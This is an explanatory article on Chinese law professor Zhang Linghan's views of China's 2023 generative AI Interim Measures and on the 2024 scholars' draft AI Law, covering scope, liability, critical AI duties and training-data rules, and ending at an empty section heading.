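# Zhang Linghan on China's 2023 generative AI measures and the 2024 scholars' draft AI Law

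## Zhang Linghan and the rules China issued in 2023

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a Chinese law professor who studies how the law should treat algorithms, online platforms and artificial intelligence. In 2023 Zhang wrote about China's first binding rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, and a year later led the group of academics behind a proposed national AI Law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a draft of the 2023 rules for public comment on 11 April (the April draft). In July the CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The two versions differ a good deal, so a criticism of one may not apply to the other.

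Zhang's staff profile at China University of Political Science and Law (2022), which the university has since updated, lists Zhang as a professor and doctoral supervisor at the Institute of Data Law. Zhang earned three law degrees at Jilin University, works on civil and commercial law as well as data law, and has written a book on tort liability for online virtual property and another, *Governing Power*, on the regulation of algorithms. The biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the same two books. The byline of *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), an April 2026 China Daily survey of the AI rules China had issued since 2022, also calls Zhang director of the university's Institute for AI Law and Governance.

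People outside China read Zhang partly for clues to what regulators are thinking. The university profile lists years of advisory work on legislation about algorithms, platforms, data security and AI. It also lists seats on expert committees of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, both of which co-signed the Interim Measures. This shows a standing connection with bodies that issue such rules, but the profile does not name the laws and rules on which Zhang advised, so it is not evidence that Zhang contributed to the 2023 text. CERRE's *Zhang Linghan*, a biography from a Brussels think tank on regulation, also mentions the advisory work and adds that Zhang was on TIME magazine's 2024 list of influential people in AI.

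The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Zhang as a member of a new advisory body on AI. The Secretary-General announced the body on 26 October 2023, more than two months after the Interim Measures took effect. Zhang was one of two members from Chinese institutions; the other was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### Where a CAC rule stands in Chinese law

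The Interim Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), which ranks below both statutes and administrative regulations. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes statutes. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Standing Committee normally deliberates on a bill at three meetings before voting, publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment unless its leadership decides otherwise, and sends the adopted law to the President for signature. The State Council (the cabinet) makes administrative regulations, which rank below statutes, and the Premier signs them. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that ministries, other State Council agencies with regulatory powers and bodies that a statute designates may issue departmental rules, which the State Council may review once they are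 on file.

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, signed by the heads of seven agencies rather than by the Premier or the President. English-language commentary often blurs this distinction. Sun and Zeng, two legal researchers in New York and Hong Kong, call the measures an "administrative regulation" in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, their comparison of the draft and final texts. Chinese law reserves that term for the State Council's own instruments. The difference matters in practice because agencies can issue rules quickly, and these took effect only about four months after the April draft. But a departmental rule has to fit within the statutes above it. Article 1 lists the ones on which the Interim Measures rest: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and, added after the April draft, the Law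 on Scientific and Technological Progress.

The 2023 measures built on two earlier sets of rules. The Provisions on algorithm recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover the systems that rank, select and push content on platforms. The Provisions on deep synthesis, also from 2022, cover synthetic media such as deepfakes. Sheehan recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the deep synthesis rules required providers to watermark AI-generated content, and that the two sets together created and then amended a registry of algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the registry as a government repository of information on how developers train their algorithms, and notes that the generative AI draft reused it. In the Legal Daily (法治日报) interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng classes the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and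 generative AI as departmental rules, and suggests moving algorithm filing and security assessment to a higher legal level in due course.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

Comments on the April draft closed on 10 May 2023. The CAC approved a revised text at an internal meeting on 23 May, according to the order that precedes the official Chinese version, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The order is dated 10 July, and the text came out on 13 July. The order records the consent of the other six agencies but does not date it, so the seven weeks between approval and signature may have been spent on sign-off, further edits, or both.

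Sun and Zeng think that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from legal experts, state-affiliated research institutes and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. They infer this from the match between these groups' public comments and the CAC's later changes. There was also pressure from the Politburo, which met on 28 April 2023, in the middle of the comment period. The official questions and answers, which the Fushun police bureau reposted in 抚顺市公安局's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, give as the first reason for the rules a Politburo instruction to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The final text adds whole articles that encourage AI. Article 5 promotes applications across industries, and Article 6 promotes home-grown chips and algorithms, shared computing power and public training data. Article 3 commits the state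 to graded and categorised supervision (分类分级), under which the strictness of a rule depends on the type of AI and the harm it could do. Article 16 leaves it to the responsible departments to define the grades.

Both versions define their scope in Article 2, and readers soon disagreed about the wording of the April draft. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated it as covering the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and, separately, the provision of services to the public. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, consider that translation misleading. They read the Chinese as covering the development or use of a product only where it served the public in mainland China. Even on their reading the scope was unclear, because the draft did not define "the public",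 and they asked whether it would cover a service licensed to one private company for in-house use.

An insurance company might run a chatbot only for its own staff, to look things up in internal manuals. In May 2023 its lawyers could not have said with confidence whether the draft applied. On the wide reading, the draft covered the company simply because it used the product. The company would then have faced at least the possibility of a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launch (Article 6), responsibility for the legality of the training data (Article 7), identity checks on its own employees (Article 9) and a deadline for retraining the model after a bad answer (Article 15).

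A new third paragraph in Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, research institutions, universities and other organisations that develop or apply generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore do not cover the insurer's staff chatbot, or a university laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory. If the insurer puts the same chatbot on its website for customers, the rules apply in full. The exemption applies only to these measures. The Personal Information Protection Law still governs how the insurer handles its employees' data, and Sun and Zeng point out that the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply whether or not a service is open to the public.

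The company that sells the insurer its model is a harder case. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's model. Sun and Zeng mention an expert opinion on the CAC's public WeChat account that favours leaving such supply between organisations unregulated, but the measures contain no clause to that effect.

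**Training data and accuracy.** Article 7 of the April draft required providers to be able to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Article 4 added that generated content "shall be true and accurate". No provider could honestly guarantee this, because language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the open internet, and sometimes produce false statements even when their sources are sound. The Carnegie Endowment called the demand "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots.

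The final Article 7 requires providers to take "effective measures" to raise the quality of training data and to improve the same four properties. Article 4 now requires effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from a duty of outcome to a duty of conduct. Under the draft, one batch of false documents in the training set alone was arguably a breach. Under the final text, a regulator has to judge whether the provider did enough about data quality. The text does not define "effective", so the regulator has plenty of discretion. Article 7 also gained a requirement to use foundation models from lawful sources. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, on which others build specialised models and services. The requirement matters to the many companies that build on someone else's model.

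If a user reported that a chatbot had produced prohibited content, Article 15 of the draft required the provider to filter it and, within three months, to use further training or similar methods to stop the model from generating it again. The Interim Measures dropped the deadline, but Article 14 still lists further training among the steps a provider must take to correct the problem. The duty now applies only to illegal content, whereas the draft covered any content that failed to meet its requirements. The provider must also report the illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

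Article 6 of the draft required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures keeps both duties, but only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This is the usual English translation, and it roughly means services that could sway public opinion or move people to act together. Sun and Zeng reported in June 2023 that seven Chinese scholars had proposed this narrowing. Its practical effect is less certain, because a general chatbot with millions of users could plausibly meet the description. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to open their services to the public. Sun and Zeng caution that some may have filed voluntarily as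 a precaution.

Article 20 of the draft set penalties for violations that no higher law penalized. Regulators could issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct. In serious cases, or if a provider refused to correct the violation, they could suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 21 of the Interim Measures keeps these penalties except the fine and termination. The fine was trivial for a large technology company, and providers can still be fined under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which regulators must apply first under both versions.

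Not all of the smaller changes favour providers. The main ones, which 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison from the law firm Han Kun, sets out word by word, are these:

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identity information (Art. 9) | No such article; providers must sign a service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
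| Over-reliance and addiction | Precautions for all users (Art. 10) | Precautions for minors (Art. 10) |
| Profiling | No profiling from users' inputs and usage (Art. 11) | Ban on profiling gone; new ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of business ethics or social morality (Art. 19) | For illegal activity: warn, restrict, suspend or end the service, keep records and report (Art. 14) |
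| Information for regulators | Descriptions of training data, annotation rules and basic algorithms (Art. 17) | Explanations during inspections, with technical and data support; officials must keep what they learn confidential (Art. 19) |
| Services from abroad | No separate article | The CAC notifies other bodies to take technical measures against services that break the rules (Art. 20) |

The Interim Measures kept one heavy obligation from the draft, changing only its wording. Article 5 of the draft made the provider bear responsibility as the producer of whatever its product generated. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider bear responsibility as a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). The draft's term had no established legal meaning, but the new one comes from the CAC's 2019 provisions on online content, which divide duties among those who produce content,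 the platforms that carry it and the people who use it.

The category of content producer, borrowed from the 2019 provisions, fits chatbot providers awkwardly. In its explanation of those provisions, the CAC defines a content producer as a person or organisation that creates, reproduces or publishes content online. A chatbot's provider builds and runs the system, but the user decides what to ask, and the provider usually sees the output only afterwards, if at all. Sun and Zeng conclude that the extent of the provider's responsibility remains unclear and may stay so until the CAC investigates an actual case. Article 9 also requires a service agreement, in which the provider and user can divide some rights and duties, but Sun and Zeng think a provider cannot use it to pass all responsibility to the user.

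## What Zhang argued about the draft and final measures

Zhang's main work on generative AI in 2023 was *The Legal Positioning and Hierarchical Governance of Generative AI* (Zhang, 2023), published in the July issue of Modern Law Science (现代法学), a journal of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. In the abstract, Zhang criticises China's existing regulatory framework but does not mention the April draft or the Interim Measures. Zhang commented on the final text in the business magazine Caijing on 14 July, the day after its release. The best-documented complaints about particular clauses of the April draft came from other people, including an unnamed group of seven scholars.

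### Why the existing rules fit generative AI badly

China's earlier rules dealt with algorithms built for a single task, such as recommendation systems. One company usually builds and runs a recommendation system, so a regulator can ask that company what the system does. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* contrasts such task-specific systems with large language models, which are general-purpose. The same model can draft a contract, write code or answer a question about medicines, and its developer may not know how a customer uses it.

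Zhang gives two reasons why the old framework does not fit generative AI. One is that existing rules sort companies into technology supporters, service providers and content producers, whereas the generative AI industry has formed layers: foundation models, specialised models for particular fields, and the services people use. None of the three roles describes a company that trains a foundation model well. Such a company does more than support someone else's service, because its model generates the content, but it may never deal with the service's users.

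Zhang's other reason is that generative AI spreads content differently and has different technical indicators, which makes the old regulatory tools hard to apply. Other writers give examples. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, wrote in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*, a forum on the April draft, that keyword censorship would not work on chatbots, because each user asks a question and gets an answer almost at once. The algorithm registry is also hard to apply. According to Sheehan, a company must file the form of its service and the "application setting" of its algorithm, among other items. A foundation model that thousands of businesses use has no single application setting.

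Zhang therefore wants the law to regulate the model itself, and to replace scenario-by-scenario rules with a system that has different aims at different layers. Sheehan, writing in the DigiChina forum, also saw a weakness in the scenario-by-scenario method. The deep synthesis rules already covered almost the same uses as the April draft, yet the CAC had to write new rules within months because it had designed the old ones for deepfakes. But Sheehan also thought the method let the CAC move fast, because it could reuse tools such as the registry. A layered system would take longer to build and would need a settled picture of how the industry is organised, but in mid-2023 the Chinese chatbot industry was only months old.

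This criticism continued after the final text was issued. In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, Qin Ruibiao (2024) argues that the Interim Measures still depend on ideas from before large models: risk grading, platform responsibility, and algorithmic transparency. Qin and Zhang agree that the law has not caught up with companies that sell access to a model as a service. But Qin considers graded supervision outdated, while Zhang keeps it for specialised models.

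### The three layers and a hospital chatbot

Zhang calls foundation models a new kind of digital infrastructure. They can serve any industry, and they produce both content for people and synthetic data that developers can use to train other systems. For these models, Zhang wants the law to promote development. For specialised models, Zhang proposes a prudent and tolerant approach, with graded and categorised supervision and "reasonable" safe harbours, which shield providers from liability for users' wrongs if they act properly once notified. For services, Zhang recommends a reasonable tolerance for error and agile governance, in which regulators adjust the rules quickly as problems appear.

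A hypothetical case helps test the scheme. One company trains a foundation model, a medical software firm adapts it using clinical texts, and a hospital offers the adapted model as a chatbot on its website. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot wrongly answers that they are, and the patient takes both and falls ill.

The company that trained the foundation model would probably not be responsible for this one mistake, just as an electricity supplier must deliver a safe current but is not responsible for every appliance its customers plug in. The law might still require the developer to keep the model secure or to tell customers about known weaknesses. Zhang's abstract states the aim of the rules at this layer but does not specify the duties.

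The software firm is in the middle layer. Bad medical advice can injure people, so a graded system would presumably put this model in a strict class and might require tests on drug interactions before release. The safe harbour is harder to apply. Safe harbours come from the law on online platforms, where a platform avoids liability for a user's unlawful post by removing it after a complaint. In the hospital case, the user did nothing wrong, and any complaint arrives after the patient has fallen ill. To protect the software firm, the safe harbour would have to cover the model's own mistakes, perhaps only if the firm had met the duties for its class and fixed the fault promptly.

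The hospital runs the service, but a regulator that tolerates some error would not punish it for one false answer if it had taken sensible precautions, such as telling patients to check with a pharmacist. The regulator would expect a correction and might soon warn other hospitals about questions on drug combinations. Compensating the patient is a separate matter of civil liability, on which Zhang and six co-authors proposed rules in 2024.

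The April draft made no such division. Its Article 5 put responsibility for content on whoever offered the service, including a company that supplied a model through a programming interface. In the DigiChina forum, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who was then also on OpenAI's board, called this "appealingly simple" but objected that it would make the original developer liable even for a client's decisions about app design. If the hospital had switched off the advice to see a pharmacist, the developer of the foundation model would still have been responsible for the answer.

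Sun and Zeng expected the duties to fall on the public-facing company, which would then try to pass the risk back to developers by contract. A large hospital group might manage to do this, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The draft's three-month deadline would also have been a problem, because a hospital that rents a model through an interface usually cannot retrain it.

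The main advantage of Zhang's scheme is that it can give each company duties it can carry out. It works less well when one company occupies every layer. Baidu developed the Ernie chatbot and, as the China scholar Rogier Creemers noted in the same forum, announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods. After a bad answer, a regulator would first have to decide which layer was at fault, and Baidu would have a reason to blame the layer with the lightest rules.

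The comparison with infrastructure could also support stricter rules than Zhang's emphasis on development suggests. A fault at a power station can affect everyone on the grid, and a fault in a foundation model can pass into every service that uses it. Governments commonly both promote infrastructure and regulate its safety.

### Objections to the April draft

Companies and lawyers objected most clearly to the guarantee of accurate training data. Sun and Zeng report that industry representatives and practising lawyers doubted the guarantee was technically feasible, because developers train models on open internet text and synthetic data. They also questioned what standard of accuracy the CAC would apply. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out that the rule on output was also vague, because the draft did not explain whether an incomplete answer counted as false. For example,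 it was unclear whether a hospital chatbot would break the rule if it correctly listed three side effects but left out a fourth.

Toner thought the data requirements could conceivably push Chinese developers to build better filters, but would more likely leave them short of data. A China Daily article (2023), published the day before the comment period closed, warned that the AI industry was likely to bear "heavy transaction and social costs".

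Open-source models made the duties even harder to meet. Many businesses start from a model that anyone can download and that several contributors may have modified in turn, often without a full account of the training data. As Sun and Zeng point out, a company at the end of such a chain may be unable to describe the data to regulators. This supports Zhang's case for layers more than it supports the general complaint that the draft was too strict, because even the relaxed duty in the final text falls on a provider that may lack the necessary information.

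The seven scholars had asked for the narrower security assessment that ended up in Article 17, whereas the draft measures assumed that every generative AI service can sway public opinion. Sun and Zeng do not name the seven, so it is unclear from their account whether Zhang was one of them. The 2024 scholars' draft also has seven authors, but this is not evidence that they are the same people.

The scholars' proposal and Zhang's layers would both spare low-risk services, but they sort services differently. A hospital chatbot that answers patients one at a time about their medicines might need no security assessment under the scholars' test, because it has little capacity to mobilise anyone. Under a system that graded models by the harm they could do, regulators would probably examine a medical model early.

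### Zhang's view of the final text, and the case against leniency

Zhang Linghan's commentary in Caijing was presented as "six highlights" of the new rules, and its headline added that not developing is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全). Angela Huyue Zhang, a different legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, cites the piece in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for a much freer English version, in which the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to "our national security". The headline does not mention the nation, and 安全 means safety as well as security. An editor may have written the headline, so it is weak evidence of Zhang Linghan's reasoning, though it fits the journal article's call for development-oriented rules on foundation models.

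Angela Huyue Zhang reads the Interim Measures as a signal to investors, regulators and judges that the parts of government in favour of AI development had prevailed over those that wanted strict control. She expects regulators and judges to be more lenient as a result. In the short term, this may help Chinese companies compete with American and European ones. But she warns that harms may build up unnoticed, because the measures exempt internal and business uses and because security assessments concentrate on controlling information. For example, a hospital chatbot could pass a test for political content and still be wrong about drug interactions.

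Angela Huyue Zhang cites a count by Baidu's founder, Robin Li, as evidence of how much goes on outside the rules. By January 2024 companies and institutions had introduced 238 large language models in China, of which about 40 had regulatory approval. Some of the others may have been research projects or unfinished products, so the gap does not mean that nearly 200 risky systems were in use. The rest of her argument relies on the government's record in the energy crisis of 2021 and the control of Covid-19. In both cases, she argues, the authorities acted forcefully but late, when the damage was costly or difficult to reverse.

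This criticism also bears on the agile governance that Zhang Linghan recommends. Tolerating errors is reasonable if regulators learn of them soon and respond. But Angela Huyue Zhang sees a "chronic information deficit" in China's regulatory hierarchy. If she is right, the same tolerance would let a faulty medical chatbot keep misleading patients. Both scholars also compare AI to basic infrastructure. Zhang Linghan uses the comparison to argue for promoting foundation models, while Angela Huyue Zhang likens AI to electricity to explain why so many agencies have a stake in it and find it hard to regulate together.

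Abiri and Huang (2023) disagree that the measures are lenient. Their paper, *A Red Flag*, describes them as a deliberate decision to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. The wording of the final text favours Angela Huyue Zhang's reading, since the CAC weakened or removed many of the draft's duties, but the way officials applied it gives Abiri and Huang some support. According to Sheehan, regulators began to use the algorithm registry almost as a licensing system, withholding acceptance until satisfied that a model was safe. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed tests that required more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. The tests allowed some error, as Zhang Linghan had recommended, but they covered topics such as politics and ideology rather than the accuracy of medical advice.

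### Whether Zhang influenced the Interim Measures

Article 3 of the Interim Measures calls for supervision that is tolerant and prudent (包容审慎) as well as graded and categorised. Zhang's abstract uses the same terms, in a slightly different order, for specialised models. But "tolerant and prudent" was already in use by 2020, when, according to Sheehan, Tencent's research institute urged governments to take that approach to deep synthesis.

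The journal article itself probably came out too late to influence the measures. The CAC approved the revised text in May, 13 days after comments closed, and the article was published in July. Officials could still have seen a manuscript or made late changes. Outside experts could also have influenced the text earlier, because the CAC consults them before it publishes a draft as well as afterwards. Sheehan found that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred of them. Some give general advice and others write parts of the text, and the CAC does not always disclose who they are.

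Zhang may well have been among these experts. A close friend of Zhang, who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs, says Zhang contributed actively to China's consultations on AI regulation, but does not mention the 2023 measures. If Zhang already sat on the expert committees of the industry and public security ministries in the spring of 2023, those ministries could have asked Zhang for advice when the CAC sent them the text.

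Other evidence makes a special role for Zhang less likely. Sheehan infers that the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau led the work on the generative AI draft, whereas a different bureau had written the rules on recommendation and deep synthesis. Bureau heads often rely on their own networks of experts, so a scholar who had advised on the earlier rules might not have had a part in the new ones. In July 2023, the Carnegie Endowment named a research academy linked to the industry ministry and an institute at Tsinghua University as the most notable sources of ideas for Chinese AI rules.

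The final text also lacks Zhang's central proposals. It has no safe harbour and no separate regimes for foundation models, specialised models and services. Article 6 supports computing power and training data, which developers of foundation models need, but it does not treat the models as infrastructure. Article 9 still treats generative AI providers as content producers, which is part of the framework that Zhang found unsuitable.

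The changes Zhang would probably have welcomed have several other possible causes. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, credits public feedback for the substantial revisions. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima 川島, 2025) describes a sharp turn from control towards innovation between April and July. Political pressure also continued after the Politburo's April meeting. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on 12 July, the day before the final text came out (Jia and Wang, 2023, *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*).

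Advisers who helped draft the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that a magazine exposé had prompted the clause protecting delivery workers whose schedules are set by software. No comparable account has come to light linking Zhang to a clause in the Interim Measures.

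## What the 2024 scholars' draft AI Law would do

On 16 March 2024, eight months after the Interim Measures came out, Zhang and six co-authors released the scholars' draft, a complete text for a national statute on AI. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles in nine chapters. They published it through the WeChat account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law.

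Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, is first in the list of drafters. The others are Yang Jianjun (Northwest University of Political Science and Law), Cheng Ying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), Zhao Jingwu (Beihang University), Han Xuzhi (East China University of Political Science and Law), Zheng Zhifeng (Southwest University of Political Science and Law) and Xu Xiaoben (Zhongnan University of Economics and Law). A notice from the law firm Akin Gump, *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), credits seven law schools, but Cheng's academy is a research body linked to the industry ministry.

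The scholars' draft has no legal force, and Article 96 leaves its starting date blank. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). The draft is separate from the government's own bill, which was not public when Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) described the State Council's plans in April 2024. A trade press report, MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024), attributes the drafting to "the instigation of the government". That could mean that the government commissioned the draft, or only that the State Council prompted it by announcing in June 2023 that it wanted an AI Law. Two groups of academics responded to that announcement with drafts, according to McLellan, Leung and Qu's *Regulating AI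 in China* (2024).

### Who would be covered, and by which regulator

Article 2 of the scholars' draft covers the development, provision and use of AI in mainland China, as well as activity elsewhere that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations there. The law would therefore cover the insurance company whose staff-only chatbot falls outside the Interim Measures, at least as a user. Under Article 37, for instance, the company could not dismiss an employee based solely on an AI assessment.

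In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium in Beihang University's social science journal, Han explains that the draft law would cover developers whose products reach third parties or the public. Han says it leaves out pure research because many university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules. Article 95 accordingly excludes research, as well as personal and family use and free and open-source AI. The Central Military Commission would make separate rules for military AI.

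Before offering anything, every developer and provider would have to assess its security risks, including bias and harm to individuals (Article 42). They could do this themselves or hire someone, and would have to keep the report for at least three years. Nothing in the article requires them to submit it, so a company could keep the report on file until an inspector asked for it.

The draft creates no new AI regulator. Article 59 leaves supervision to the existing departments of the State Council, each within its own field, and to local departments from county level upwards. Under Article 60, these departments write rules for their industries, organise risk assessments, investigate violations and handle complaints. Health officials would presumably supervise a hospital chatbot, and transport officials a self-driving car, but no department is the obvious supervisor of a foundation model used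 in both. Cheng raises this problem in the symposium, citing a British government white paper, and wants the law to leave room for new coordinating bodies. Article 58 provides for a national coordination mechanism to guide strategy and draw up standards, but does not say who would sit on it or whether it could settle a dispute between two ministries.

Article 61 bases graded and categorised supervision on how important an AI system is to the economy and society and how much harm it could do. Regulators would write the grades and keep revising them. Like the Interim Measures, the draft leaves the grades to be decided later, except for its top class, critical AI.

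### Critical AI

Article 50 puts three kinds of system in this class: AI in critical information infrastructure, such as the networks behind power or banking; AI with a significant impact on a person's life, freedom or dignity; and any foundation model that reaches a certain level of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use. Other laws and regulations could add to the list.

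The draft gives no figures for foundation models. In the symposium, Zhang describes this group as models at a certain level of capability, whereas Article 50's criteria are size and use. A newer model may outperform an older and larger one, so a threshold based only on parameters would soon cover the wrong models, and regulators would have to keep adjusting it.

Regulators would first identify critical AI and announce the results (Article 62). A provider notified of its status would have seven working days to register on a national platform. The department in charge would then have 30 working days to complete the record or ask for more material (Article 53). Formally, this is a filing rather than a licence, and no clause requires the provider to suspend its service in the meantime. But regulators have used filings under the Interim Measures almost as a licensing system, and they could do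 the same here by repeatedly asking for more material.

The continuing duties fall mainly on both developers and providers:

- They must set up a security management body and name a person responsible for AI protection (Article 52).
- They must assess security risks at least once a year, fix what they find and report to the regulator (Article 54).
- They must tell users about security risks and give them a practical means of human supervision (Article 55).
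- They must have an emergency plan, activate it at once after an incident, take remedial measures and report promptly (Article 56). They may interrupt the system if necessary.
- They must report mergers, divisions and dissolutions, so that a critical system does not lose its responsible owner unnoticed (Article 57).

Article 51 also requires developers and providers to plan and build security measures along with the system, and sets rules for the people who label training data. The draft doesn't define "promptly" in hours, which leaves a company some room to investigate before it reports. In the symposium, Zhang defends the whole arrangement on the grounds that placing the heavy duties on critical AI leaves ordinary developers and providers with less to do. How much less depends on how broadly regulators interpret "dignity", which both a recruitment tool and a face filter could affect.

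### Training data, automated decisions and general-purpose AI

In 2024, McLellan and colleagues knew of no reported Chinese case on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted material without a licence. Article 24 of the draft would allow this on three conditions. The use must differ from the data's original purpose or function, it must not affect the normal use of the data, and it must not unreasonably harm the owner's rights. A developer that met all three would not need permission or have to pay, but would have to mark the source conspicuously.

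A developer that trains a general chatbot on school textbooks could argue that textbooks exist to teach pupils, whereas training teaches a model how language works. If the chatbot is then sold as a replacement for the textbooks, the publisher has a good argument on all three conditions. The duty to mark sources is also awkward, because a training set may contain billions of documents and the article does not specify where the marking should go. Copyright owners would have no right to opt out under the draft. Kazeeva (2026) notes in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that a later version of a rival proposal gives them one, though it limits free use to open-source foundation models.

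Cheng makes a practical case for relaxing copyright. Research for the symposium piece found that Chinese large models trained mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Their Chinese data came largely from local government portals and major news sites, because copyright kept developers from using better collections, such as the academic database CNKI. These findings explain why developers want the exception, but they do not show that it would leave the owners of those collections no worse off.

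Article 35 lets anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and have a human take part in a new one. A bank customer refused a loan by software could use all three rights, and could sue under Article 40 if the provider rejected the request. The word "solely" weakens the protection, because if a clerk clicks "approve" on every recommendation, the bank can say that a human took part. Users may also withdraw from AI or refuse it, except where it is part of a product's basic functions.

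Article 77 deals with general-purpose AI, which Article 94 defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. The Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the article's English heading uses "AGI". But the translator prefers "general AI" in a note, because the definition does not require human-like cognition. Large chatbots could already meet this definition. Developers of general-purpose AI would have to keep it safe through value alignment, meaning techniques that make a system act in line with human values, and other means. They would also have to assess its safety regularly, report the results to the regulator and make the system more transparent. The article does not set a test for alignment or specify an assessment result that would require a developer to stop.

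### Liability, and a case of defamation

The draft bases compensation on fault. Under Article 85, the provider of an ordinary AI product is liable if the product causes damage and the provider has failed in its duties under the law. The provider of critical AI is liable for damage unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

This would help the patient who fell ill after a hospital chatbot gave wrong advice about two medicines. The chatbot affects life and health, so it would probably count as critical AI. The patient would still have to show that the answer caused the illness, but the hospital would have to prove that it took proper care, perhaps with its yearly assessments and tests on drug interactions. If it could not prove this, it would have to compensate the patient, and could then recover the money from the producer or seller of a defective product (Article 88). If the hospital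 had insurance, the patient could claim directly from the insurer (Article 91).

Different rules apply when a user causes the harm. Suppose a small company runs a writing app built on another firm's foundation model, which it accesses through a paid interface. A user has the app write a false news story saying that a named restaurant owner poisoned customers, then posts it. The user is at fault and owes compensation under Article 86.

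The app company can rely on the safe harbour in Article 87. The restaurant owner sends the company a notice with basic evidence and proof of identity. The company must promptly forward the notice to the user, and must take measures such as blocking the prompts or closing the account. If it does nothing for a week while the user produces five more stories, it becomes jointly and severally liable with the user for the additional damage, so the owner can claim all of that damage from either of them. If the company knew or should have known about the defamation and failed to act, it shares liability with the user even without a notice.

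Article 90 places liability on those who build, provide or use the derived AI. The firm behind the closed model is also liable only if it knew or should have known of illegal activity with its model and failed to act. If the restaurant owner had also written to the model firm, and the firm had kept serving the same requests, it could be liable too. Article 90 also requires the model firm to sign a contract with the app company on permitted uses, risks and liability.

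If the model is open-source and the app company runs a copy on its own computers, the user and the app company are in the same position as before. But the model's developer is exempt under Article 90, even if it knows about the stories. Han justifies this in the symposium by saying that those who release open models cannot effectively control what others do with them. That is true in this case, because the developer has no account it can close to cut off the app company.

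The draft does not settle which fault rule applies if the closed model is large enough to count as critical AI. Article 85 would make its provider prove that it was not at fault, while Article 90 would make it liable only for what it knew or should have known. Article 90 is more specific and would probably prevail. The safe harbour also covers only wrongs that a user commits. If someone asks an innocent question about the restaurant and the app generates the false claim of poisoning, the owner has to rely on Article 85 and show that the company failed in a duty, such as the Article 47 duty to take measures against false and harmful content.

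Article 89 adds punitive damages for serious cases in which a wrongdoer knew of significant safety risks and did nothing. Article 92 would let prosecutors and consumer organisations sue when a provider's violations harm many people. Under Article 93, a company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates, corrects the problem and accepts punishment may have its administrative penalties reduced or waived. Developers and providers that admit guilt may also get relief from criminal penalties. Relief from these penalties does not reduce what they owe to the restaurant owner.

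### The size of a fine

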